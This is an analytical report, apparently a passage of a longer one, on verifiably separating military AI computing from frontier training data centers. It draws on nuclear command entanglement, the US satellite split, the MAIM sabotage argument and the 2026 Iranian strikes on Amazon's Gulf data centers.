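# Verifiably separating military computing from frontier AI training

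## Military and commercial AI computing: the terms needed

Separating military computing from frontier AI training is an idea from arms control. States would keep the computers that serve their armed forces and intelligence agencies in separate facilities, tell other states where those facilities are, and keep military work out of the data centers that train the most capable AI models. An attack on AI training would then not also be an attack on military systems, and rivals could inspect the civilian sites without gaining access to a defense network.

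Suppose a cloud company owns three buildings. It uses the first to train a new AI model, a single job that occupies tens of thousands of chips for three months. It uses the second to run the finished model for the public. The third holds a defense ministry's systems: maintenance records, satellite images, planning software and a copy of the same model. All three contain the same kinds of chip, and the company could swap their roles next year with little change to the buildings themselves.

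### Training, fine-tuning and inference

In this report, an AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that does arithmetic with them. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. The arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips that do many multiplications and additions at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 is common enough that analysts count other chips in "H100-equivalents".

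Training sets a model's weights. The developer splits a huge body of text and other data into batches and divides each batch among groups of accelerators. Each group calculates how to change the weights so that the model predicts its share better. The groups then exchange these corrections over the network, add them up, apply the result and start on the next batch. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model a large run as repeating this cycle about once a second, drawing more power while the chips compute than while they communicate. Their power traces come from a statistical model rather than a measured site, so the rate is only indicative.

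A frontier training run, the kind that produces one of the most capable models of its time, needs very fast links between all its accelerators, because none can begin the next step until the slowest has finished the last. Such links are easiest to arrange at one site, though developers can also spread a run across more clusters, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps databases of AI hardware and models. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run usually takes thousands of accelerators several days to several months. It cites Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s.

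Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and continues training on a smaller, chosen set of data, for example to make a model follow instructions or handle a navy's repair manuals. The cycle of computing and communicating is the same, but the job is usually far smaller, and a few servers running for hours or days are often enough. The exception is developers' own post-training, the further training they give a new model before release, which can be large. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* predicts that OpenAI will return to using more total training compute once it learns to scale post-training productively.

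Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. The weights of a large model rarely fit on one accelerator, so the provider spreads them over the chips of a server or a rack, and those chips exchange data constantly. Each group of chips runs its own copy of the model and doesn't need to exchange data with other groups. A provider can therefore run hundreds of copies side by side, or in different cities, and add or remove copies as demand changes. Demand varies with users' activity through the day and the week, and Mughees and colleagues point out that the provider generally cannot postpone a request without failing the person who made it.

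Training and inference differ most in scale and coordination. Training uses many thousands of chips on one job for weeks, while inference uses many small groups of chips on separate jobs indefinitely. The difference is much smaller inside a single server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates traffic within a server as a doubtful way to tell training from inference, because both benefit from fast links there.

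"The same kinds of chip" also needs some qualification, because some chips are built only for inference. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025) describes a growing class of these chips, which favor quick responses and low-precision arithmetic (8-bit or 4-bit numbers, where training typically used 16-bit). The difference in precision may already be partly out of date, since developers have probably moved much of their training to 8-bit numbers too. General-purpose accelerators still do all three jobs, and Epoch AI describes AI data centers as places where companies may experiment on, train and deploy models.

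### The size of sites and training runs

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is its total number of operations, and the estimate is simple when the hardware is known:

total FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that rate, 16,000 H100s would need about ten weeks to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure for Llama 3.1 405B in Epoch AI's list of large models.

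Developers publish much less about most other leading models, so Epoch AI estimates their training compute from scattered hints or benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). A contributor to the forum page *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos higher still, assuming 200,000 H100s or the equivalent, running for three months at 40 percent of peak. This is an outsider's estimate and is only as reliable as those assumptions.

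| Model | Year | Estimated operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | 2026 | about 10^27 | *My picture of the present in AI*, informal |

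These totals leave out the experiments that precede a run, which can take more computing than the run itself.

Analysts usually rank the sites by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene is third with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

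New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. Using the formula above, and again assuming 40 percent of peak, the whole site could repeat the Llama run in under two days and the Grok 4 run in about three weeks. Real runs would not scale so neatly, but these times are short enough that a giant site need not spend long on training, if it is used for training at all. Epoch AI cautions that operators can run many workloads (separate computing jobs) in one data center, or divide it among users.

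The owner of a data center is often not the user of its chips. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centers, hold most of the hardware. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly all they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. Competitors also rent to each other. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceXAI's older data center, Colossus 1.

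Cloud customers usually choose a region rather than a specific building. A region is a group of data centers in one area that the provider offers as a single place to run software, and the provider's systems decide which machines do the work. Some governments buy their own regions for classified work. The phrase "one data center" is also imprecise. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, using 10 kilometers as a rule of thumb. By that definition, the three buildings in the example, including the defense ministry's, could be a single data center.

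### What armed forces and intelligence agencies compute

Most public evidence concerns the United States, and even that is incomplete because the intelligence agencies classify much of their spending. Much military computing is not AI in any current sense. NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, notes that forces depend on analytic models at every level and that militaries used algorithms before computers existed.

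In logistics, for example, *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) lists forecasting which equipment will need repair, searching for bottlenecks in supply chains, and automating paperwork. Ordinary statistical software can do the forecasting, but paperwork requires drafting and summarizing, which large language models do well. The Pentagon's internal platform for such models, GenAI.mil, has 1.7 million users, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). The essay's author works for Google's public-sector business, which supplies the platform, so his enthusiasm needs discounting, though the number of users is a simple count.

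Intelligence analysis and targeting support have recently begun to use frontier models alongside narrow ones. The best-known program, Maven, began in 2017 with computer vision models that pick out vehicles, buildings or people in drone and satellite images, and it now also draws on phone locations, social media and radar. Such computer vision models are narrow, and making one doesn't require a frontier training run. According to an official cited in Steckler (2026), *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, computer vision raised the number of targets that staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, raised it to 5,000. These are an agency's figures for its own system, and they measure speed, not whether the targets were correct. Steckler doubts that the speed brought the United States strategic success in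 its war with Iran. Still, on this account, adding a frontier model to a narrow system that already found the objects greatly sped up the staff work around targeting.

A drone has to carry its computer and the battery that powers it, and enemy jamming may cut its communications link. Steckler finds that most drones in Ukraine still depend on a pilot, with small onboard models that help to recognize a target or hold a course. Defense One (2026) reports that the leading commercial models need a connection to the cloud, which makes them unreliable for troops in the field and unusable for autonomous weapons.

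Weapons simulation uses very large computers, but its main task does not involve a language model. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, calculates how aging nuclear warheads behave and helps to design new ones. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranks it as the second-fastest computer in the world, at 1.8 × 10^18 operations a second. That ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is much more precise than the arithmetic used in AI training, so the speed is not directly comparable with the chip speeds above. Power is a fairer measure, and El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025), or about a thirty-fifth of New Carlisle's capacity. El Capitan's work is not entirely separate from AI, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) also plans to use it for AI assistants trained on classified data.

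The core task of command systems is to combine reports from many sensors and units so that a commander can see the situation and give orders. A language model can be added as a convenience. For example, Toh and Ayoub mention a company that plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions for drone swarms. Early warning, which detects missile launches by satellite and radar, is a narrower task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* forecasts that AI could sift the sensor data faster and give leaders more time. A model that does one fixed task and that engineers can test exhaustively seems a better fit for this than a general one. Officials in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* insist on a human in the loop, because corrupted data might go unnoticed.

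Frontier models matter most, then, to staff who read, write and plan, and who need inference on a copy of the weights. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that "agentic workflows", in which models carry out chains of tasks, used 894 million tokens (words or parts of words) a day during the war with Iran. Inference takes roughly two operations per weight per token. If the model had been the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the 38-day campaign would have taken about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of what it took to train that model. Around a hundred H100s could have handled this, even at a tenth of their peak rate. The models actually used may be several times larger, and the count surely misses other military uses. Stanley also calls computing power a bottleneck, though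 this may have as much to do with a shortage of machines cleared for secret work as with the total. Even so, the estimate would have to be very far off for this inference to use as much computing as a frontier training run.

### Keeping the uses apart, and showing it

The central question is whether a state can keep military AI computing separate from frontier training when the same companies supply both, on similar chips and often with the same model weights. If it cannot, the two are entangled, meaning that an attack on one damages or threatens the other.

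Keeping military computing separate from frontier AI training is a different problem from proving the separation to a rival, because the proof must satisfy an adversary without revealing military secrets or model weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a facility's declared uses are what the owner claims, and they must rule out undeclared uses, including entire hidden sites. The paper's proposals cover computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips for several months. A frontier training run is well within that range, but a hundred accelerators serving a targeting staff fall below it. A rival could confirm everything a company declared about its training run and still not know what one row of racks was doing.

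## How nuclear and conventional command systems became entangled

Nuclear-armed states already face a version of this problem when their nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. One US communications satellite can carry both a launch order to a missile submarine and routine messages to a warship with no nuclear weapons. An enemy that attacked the satellite only to cut off the warship would also threaten the submarine's link. The reasoning behind the proposal to separate military computing from AI training comes from a long debate about whether to separate nuclear and conventional command systems.

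### What entanglement means

Command, control, communication and intelligence systems, or C3I, are the satellites, radars, transmitters and aircraft that let leaders see an attack coming and send orders to their forces. In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018), James Acton, co-director of the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy program, describes two ways in which nuclear C3I can be entangled with non-nuclear weapons. It can be dual-use, meaning that it also supports conventional operations, or it can be vulnerable to non-nuclear attack. Many systems are both. Separating nuclear from conventional systems addresses dual use but doesn't by itself remove the vulnerability, because a transmitter reserved for nuclear orders is still entangled if a conventional missile can destroy it.

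The weapons themselves are also entangled. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, give the example of China's DF-26 missile, which can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Some US and Russian ports host submarines both with and without nuclear weapons.

The danger begins when one side strikes a dual-use system to gain an advantage in a conventional war and thereby also weakens the other side's nuclear command. Acton calls this an incidental attack, and it can happen even if neither side wants a nuclear war.

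### Three routes to unintended nuclear war

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) describes three ways in which an incidental attack could lead to nuclear use. One, crisis instability, was already familiar to strategists. A state that fears losing its nuclear forces may disperse them, threaten to use them or, at the extreme, fire them first. Acton thinks China and Russia are most likely to have this fear, because both suspect that US conventional weapons could destroy much of their arsenals and that US missile defenses could stop whatever survived.

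Suppose US forces cut a Chinese communication link to hamper conventional missile units. If nuclear units use the same link, Chinese leaders may think a disarming attack has begun and move mobile missiles out of their bases. US analysts could easily mistake this defensive step for preparation to fire. Anti-submarine operations carry a similar risk, since the target state may be unable to tell whether they are aimed at its conventional or nuclear-armed submarines.

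Misinterpreted warning occurs when an attacked state's leaders see the systems that would detect or help to stop a nuclear attack begin to fail, and wrongly conclude that the attacker intends to launch one. In Acton's account, the attacked state is the United States, whose leaders are not afraid of being disarmed.

The damage-limitation window can arise without that mistake. The United States openly plans to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons and intercepting others in flight. This requires good intelligence to find mobile missiles and early warning to guide the interceptors. If a conventional war were degrading the intelligence and early-warning systems, US leaders might feel pressure to act even if they accepted that the enemy had no immediate nuclear plans, because the option could be gone by the time the war turned nuclear. In a preface added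 later, Acton says he doesn't expect such operations to work against China or Russia. He argues that leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they may not understand how poor it is.

A single early-warning satellite could start all three. US early-warning satellites warn of nuclear attack, and they also alert the defenses that shoot down conventional missiles. In Acton's example, Russia is firing conventional ballistic missiles at targets in Europe, and US defenses are intercepting too many of them. The sequence could then run as follows:

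1. Russia attacks the satellites so that more of its conventional missiles get through.
2. The United States loses part of its warning of nuclear attack, and part of its defense against a small nuclear strike on its own territory. Its leaders may conclude that such a strike is next, which is misinterpreted warning.
3. Even if they don't, they may worry that their defenses would now perform worse in a later nuclear war. This is the damage-limitation window.
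4. The United States threatens nuclear use, or bombs anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia to protect the satellites it has left.
5. Russian leaders see strikes far inside their borders and begin to fear for their own nuclear forces, which is crisis instability.

Acton and his co-authors think that if US forces also hit Russian early-warning satellites, Russia might start the launch sequence for its long-range missiles so it could fire them at very short notice if its ground radars were destroyed or detected an attack.

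This reasoning is about a war that hasn't happened. The early steps are the easiest to believe, because China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on entangled targets. The later steps depend on what frightened people would infer, and Acton considers nuclear threats and conventional strikes more likely than immediate nuclear use. Most Chinese and Russian experts don't regard accidental escalation as a serious risk. Acton and colleagues reply that this confidence makes accidental escalation more likely, since leaders who rule out accidents will assume the worst about an ambiguous event. This is plausible, but it seems hard to test in peacetime.

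### Why states combine the systems

Nuclear and conventional command systems often became entangled for reasons of money or administrative convenience. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment volume of Russian and Chinese views attributes Russia's basing of nuclear and conventional forces together to economic and administrative considerations, and explicitly not to a plan to deter US strikes. According to Acton's *For Better or for Worse* (2019), cost-cutting after the Cold War left the US nuclear command system with fewer backups, so each remaining dual-use system matters more.

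Shared technology also encourages entanglement. A sensor that can detect a nuclear missile launch can also detect a conventional one, so there is little reason to use it only for nuclear warning. Nuclear and conventional versions of the same missile can also share transport, maintenance and trained crews. David Logan, a scholar of China's nuclear forces, suggests that this is one reason China mixes nuclear and conventional missile units. Another reason may be bureaucratic, because mixing helps the Rocket Force, the service that runs China's land-based missiles, keep control of all of them.

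Some states have deliberately mixed nuclear and conventional forces to deter an attack. Wilson and Rumbaugh (2023) recall in *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space* that in the 1950s NATO placed short-range nuclear weapons among the infantry in West Germany, so that an invading Soviet army could not avoid them. Some analysts think this helped to prevent a war. China may have a similar reason to keep its nuclear and conventional missiles mixed, and a state could mix military and civilian AI computing for the same reason.

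### The split in US satellite communications

The clearest attempt to separate nuclear and conventional command systems involves the satellites that carry US nuclear orders. The United States launched five Milstar satellites between 1994 and 2003, and six successors, called Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF), between 2010 and 2020. These satellites have one mode for messages that must get through during a nuclear war, such as those to missile crews and submarines, and another that carries much more data for conventional ships and aircraft. Destroying one of the satellites would probably harm both services.

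The Pentagon plans to replace them with Evolved Strategic Satcom (ESS) for nuclear communications and Protected Tactical Satcom (PTS) for conventional forces. Only ESS has to keep working in a nuclear war. It needs enough capacity for emergency orders and voice conferences. PTS should move data nearly 20 times as fast, enough to give troops in the field an internet connection. Terminals built for one system won't receive messages from the other.

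Arguing for the split, General John Hyten of the Air Force told Congress in 2016 that after an attack on a combined satellite, US leaders would not know whether the enemy meant to hamper conventional forces or to prepare a nuclear strike. Supporters also argued that simpler satellites would be cheaper and that the military could replace them more often with newer technology.

Neither argument persuaded the Pentagon's leaders. Wilson and Rumbaugh trace a series of studies from 2010 onward, during which senior officials repeatedly rejected planners' proposals for separation. A study that began in 2011 found that separation "would result in a significantly higher life cycle cost". Another, finished in 2015, concluded that combined satellites met the most demand for the money. A follow-up recommended separation for resilience, despite a projected 18 percent rise in life-cycle cost, but the leadership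 rejected it in 2016.

A change in procurement law then led to the split. Congress had given the armed services authority over most of their own programs and created a fast track with less oversight for systems that a service could prototype or field within five years. In its fiscal 2018 budget request, the Air Force still planned to put the tactical equipment on the ESS satellites. A year later, the request mentioned only room for extra equipment "as required". By the fiscal 2020 request, the tactical system could have its own satellites. That year's budget document, *Evolved Strategic SATCOM (ESS)*, notes that the program's name has changed from "Protected SATCOM Services (PSCS) - Aggregated". Funding rose from about $29 million in fiscal 2019 to a requested $172 million in fiscal 2020.

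Wilson and Rumbaugh conclude that nobody at the top of the Pentagon ever formally decided to separate nuclear from conventional communications. They rely on public documents and concede that leaders may have changed their minds, but think it more likely that they weren't involved. This makes the separation a weaker precedent for arms control. The United States acted alone, partly to improve procurement, and no treaty obliges it to show a rival what each satellite carries.

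Most of the separation is also still only planned. Boeing won a $2.8 billion contract in July 2025 for the first two ESS satellites, part of a planned $12 billion purchase, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Holding Reverse Industry Day For Evolved Strategic SATCOM*. The Space Force wants more than six satellites, with the first in orbit in fiscal 2030 and initial service in fiscal 2032.

The tactical side is also late. Defense Daily's *Space Force Awards Northrop Grumman $398 Million For Enhanced PTS-P* reports that launches of the first prototypes, due to start in 2024, have yet to begin. PTS has meanwhile grown into several programs, and GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists a "Global" and a "Resilient" version separately in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The Global version will use small satellites based on commercial designs, and its contracts have a combined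 ceiling of $4 billion, according to Viasat (2026), one of the companies building them. Until the new systems enter service, nuclear orders and conventional traffic will keep sharing the old satellites.

### Restraint without separation

States could also leave the systems combined and agree not to attack them. Acton suggests a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, because the most important warning and communication satellites orbit much higher than most others. He also suggests a norm against any cyber interference with C3I, though this would be hard to define and police, since the victim of an intrusion may mistake spying software for a weapon. He and his co-authors propose a joint US-Chinese statement recognizing the risks of non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command. The statement would not commit either side to much, but it would show that both had considered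 the problem.

Threats are another way to discourage attacks. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, warned that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command systems. Acton calls this threat disproportionate and thinks adversaries may dismiss it as bluster. He prefers milder language and steps that each state can take alone, such as making one senior official responsible for checking war plans for escalation risks.

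A state can also reduce its own need to attack. NATO keeps few troops in the Baltic states and relies on reinforcing them quickly, so in a war the United States would probably strike deep into Russia, including at C3I, to gain time. Stationing more troops in the Baltic states would reduce the need for such strikes, though Russia would certainly see it as a provocation.

When Acton made these proposals in 2018 and 2019, he thought that cooperation with Russia or China was nearly impossible and that unilateral steps were the only realistic way to start.

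### Objections to separation

For years, the Pentagon did not consider splitting the satellites because of the cost. Supporters of the split argue that tactical satellites don't need protection against nuclear effects, and that building more, simpler satellites lowers the price of each. Studies from the 1990s put the physical protection at 1 to 8 percent of a satellite's cost. Those studies leave out some related expenses, but savings on that scale are too small to answer the cost objection alone. The rest of the case depends on cheaper production and faster replacement, and the delays to PTS are not encouraging. In an earlier report on splitting up satellites, GAO warned that doing so could worsen delays in ground equipment, which had already left expensive satellites in orbit for years with limited use.

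Separation may also make the conventional system a more attractive target. An attacker who held back for fear of nuclear retaliation has less reason to hold back once the nuclear equipment is elsewhere. Hyten accepted that this was possible and argued that better protection for the nuclear system was worth it. The trade-off is easier to see as a product:

risk of nuclear escalation ≈ chance of a strike × chance that the strike escalates

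Suppose, using invented numbers, that a satellite serving both nuclear and conventional forces has a 10 percent chance of being attacked in a conventional war, and that such an attack has a 20 percent chance of leading to nuclear use. The risk of nuclear use from an attack on the satellite is then 2 percent. If putting the two functions on separate satellites tripled the chance of an attack on the conventional one but cut the chance of escalation to 5 percent, the risk would fall to 1.5 percent. If the chance of escalation fell only to 10 percent, the risk would rise to 3 percent. In both cases, conventional forces would be three times as likely to lose their satellite.

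The value of separation therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack already is. If an enemy will almost certainly attack satellites in any major war, separation can hardly make an attack more likely, so it sacrifices little deterrence. Wilson and Rumbaugh observe that supporters of separation often regard war in space as inevitable. If fear of escalation has kept satellites safe, separation gives up a valuable deterrent. Even with separate systems, a war in space could be hard to control. Communications satellites in geostationary orbit, high above the equator, all travel in the same direction and plane, so an attacking satellite can look like a repair craft as it approaches, and a harmless maneuver near a nuclear command satellite can look like an attack.

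An adversary may not believe that nuclear and tactical satellites are separate, even when they are. If it can't tell them apart, it might destroy a nuclear satellite while aiming at a tactical one, which Acton warns could be worse than hitting a dual-use satellite. The United States could openly identify the nuclear satellites, which the defense analyst Elbridge Colby has called "painting red" part of the fleet, but this helps only if the adversary believes the label. It may suspect that the United States is hiding conventional traffic on protected satellites. That suspicion wouldn't be absurd, since Wilson and Rumbaugh allow that ESS might occasionally support non-nuclear forces.

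### What made the split conceivable

The AEHF communications fleet has only six satellites, each weighing more than six tons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Brings Acquisition Reforms to New Nuclear Command and Control Program*. A government could realistically list each one and state its purpose. GAO's *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver* reports that missile warning is moving toward at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit. A fleet that large offers a different kind of safety, because losing one satellite would barely reduce a country's ability to detect missiles.

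The government also owned the satellites. The Pentagon set the requirements, paid for the hardware and could order two designs instead of one. This gave it a much stronger position than a ministry has when it rents space in a company's data center. Private firms still play a large part in the new system, and Viasat's contract includes five years of operating its satellite, but they work to the Space Force's specifications.

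Nuclear and conventional communications are also different enough to justify separate machines. An emergency order is short but has to get through during a nuclear war, while a drone's video feed mainly needs bandwidth. Missile warning is harder to separate, because the Pentagon's new warning satellites are meant to track both strategic and tactical hypersonic weapons, which are fast, maneuvering missiles. Command systems on the ground are even more entangled. According to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them. ESS and PTS will separate the satellite links but leave most of those connections in place.

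## The argument for separating AI computing from military work

Applied to AI, the argument for separation has four premises:

1. A rival may attack AI facilities, either to stop a training run or to weaken the other side's armed forces.
2. If both kinds of work share a site, an attack aimed at one also damages the other.
3. The victim will judge the attack by what it lost, whatever the attacker intended.
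4. If the two kinds of work are in separate places, the attacker can hit one and spare the other, and the victim can see that it did.

If all four are true, separation makes a limited attack on AI computing less likely to grow into a wider war. Frontier training runs are usually commercial projects, and some strategists expect rivals to sabotage them in peacetime. By contrast, the shared satellites used for nuclear command carry only military systems, and an enemy has little reason to attack them outside a war.

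### Sabotage of AI training

The best-known version of this expectation is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither nuclear power dares to strike first because the other could still destroy it.

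Hendrycks and colleagues start their argument from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it could dominate every other state if it kept control, but would endanger everyone, including itself, if it lost control. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait to find out which happens. Data centers are fairly easy to sabotage and very hard to protect, so any state that tries to build superintelligence alone should expect sabotage, which should discourage it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position without having signed an agreement.

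Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. It begins with espionage against a developer's messages, devices and buildings. Next comes covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, quietly degrading a training run or making its GPUs fail more often. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. At the top are large-scale attacks on many data centers and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyber tools partly to avoid them. They also want rivals to understand the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a hack for the start of a larger attack.

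The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to respond to an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten a state that hasn't yet attacked anyone. This is closer to preventive war, which governments have often been reluctant to start. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

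The trigger is also vague. States are supposed to act against "destabilizing" projects, but from outside, a run that leads toward superintelligence may look much like any other large run. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining thresholds among the problems with no purely technical solution. Covert sabotage can also fail to deter. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps hide sabotage, but a developer that blames bad luck learns nothing about its rival's resolve.

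Sabotage may not achieve much either. Developers can keep copies of a half-trained model elsewhere and resume from them, so a developer whose building is destroyed loses chips and time but not necessarily the model. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, there may be no single building worth attacking.

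These are good reasons to doubt that MAIM would keep the peace, but weaker reasons to doubt that a frightened government would try sabotage. The argument for separation depends only on such an attempt being possible. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that armed forces carefully integrate AI into command and control. If governments follow both recommendations, they will prepare to sabotage data centers while their rivals come to rely on similar data centers for command.

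### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

In March 2026, Iran attacked commercial data centers. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host US bases. On Sunday, March 1, "objects" struck an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). By late Monday, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had confirmed direct hits on two sites in the UAE and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a drone that landed nearby. The company reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

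AWS divides each cloud region into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centers far enough apart that one fire or power failure shouldn't affect two of them. But the zones are within 100 kilometers of each other, so one drone campaign can reach them all. In the UAE, the attacks badly impaired two of the three zones, and the extra traffic strained the third, according to Halverson in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure*. The attacks also affected one zone in Bahrain.

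The direct damage to computers may have been modest. The Czech news article *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (Centrum.cz) summarizes an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. At the worst-hit building, in Dubai, 14 server racks were out of service and the strike affected another five, but water also got in and the cooling failed. The document describes an indirect hit and a smaller fire at the second Dubai site, although AWS had publicly called both hits direct.

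Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on March 24, when repairs had hardly begun. Late that month, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might target. On April 1, an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that Iranian strikes had started a fire at a company's facility. The loss of a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline.

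TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. The claim comes from one of the combatants. Even if it is true, Amazon says it lost the region three months earlier, so the missiles would have hit equipment that customers could no longer use.

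On September 15, AWS told customers that it could not restore any data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. In the notice, quoted in Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, AWS wrote that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Most customers had already moved because AWS had been urging them to leave since March. The company was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

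The threats continued in late October, when the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and firms that help AI companies he accuses of aiding attacks on Iran. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of major AI building projects in the Gulf has generally continued anyway, though insurance has become much more expensive.

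### What Iran said about military use

Iran justified the attacks on military grounds. Republic World reports that the Guards described their targets as data centers supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. ABNA's *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, a Turkish-language article from an Iranian news agency, gives the same justification. The article is good evidence of what Iran wanted people to believe, but it does little to establish what was in the buildings.

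As far as the press reports show, nobody has identified a particular military system in the damaged buildings. US staff used commercial AI models during the war, and Republic World notes that the military's copies of Claude usually run on secure Amazon servers, but it doesn't place any of those servers in Dubai or Bahrain. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), from an online magazine critical of US military interventions, argues that Washington made the Gulf's data centers dual-use for its own armed forces. The most sensitive US work was probably elsewhere, since the government has its own cloud regions for classified computing, but contractors or less sensitive military offices could have been ordinary customers at the damaged buildings.

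An attacker needed only to suspect that some of Amazon's customers were doing military work. Amazon could not easily have shown an enemy in wartime that none of them were, because cloud providers promise their customers confidentiality.

The Gulf attacks therefore support only half of the first premise. A state attacked commercial data centers and gave their supposed military use as the reason. Nothing suggests that Iran wanted to stop a training run, or that one was under way at these sites. The other half still depends on strategic reasoning like that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

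### Whether an attack on one kind of work damages the other

Bombing a data center, and the fire, water damage and loss of cooling that follow, can affect any of its customers, whether military or civilian. Iran said it was aiming at military support, but Reuters reports that the outages affected some banking operations.

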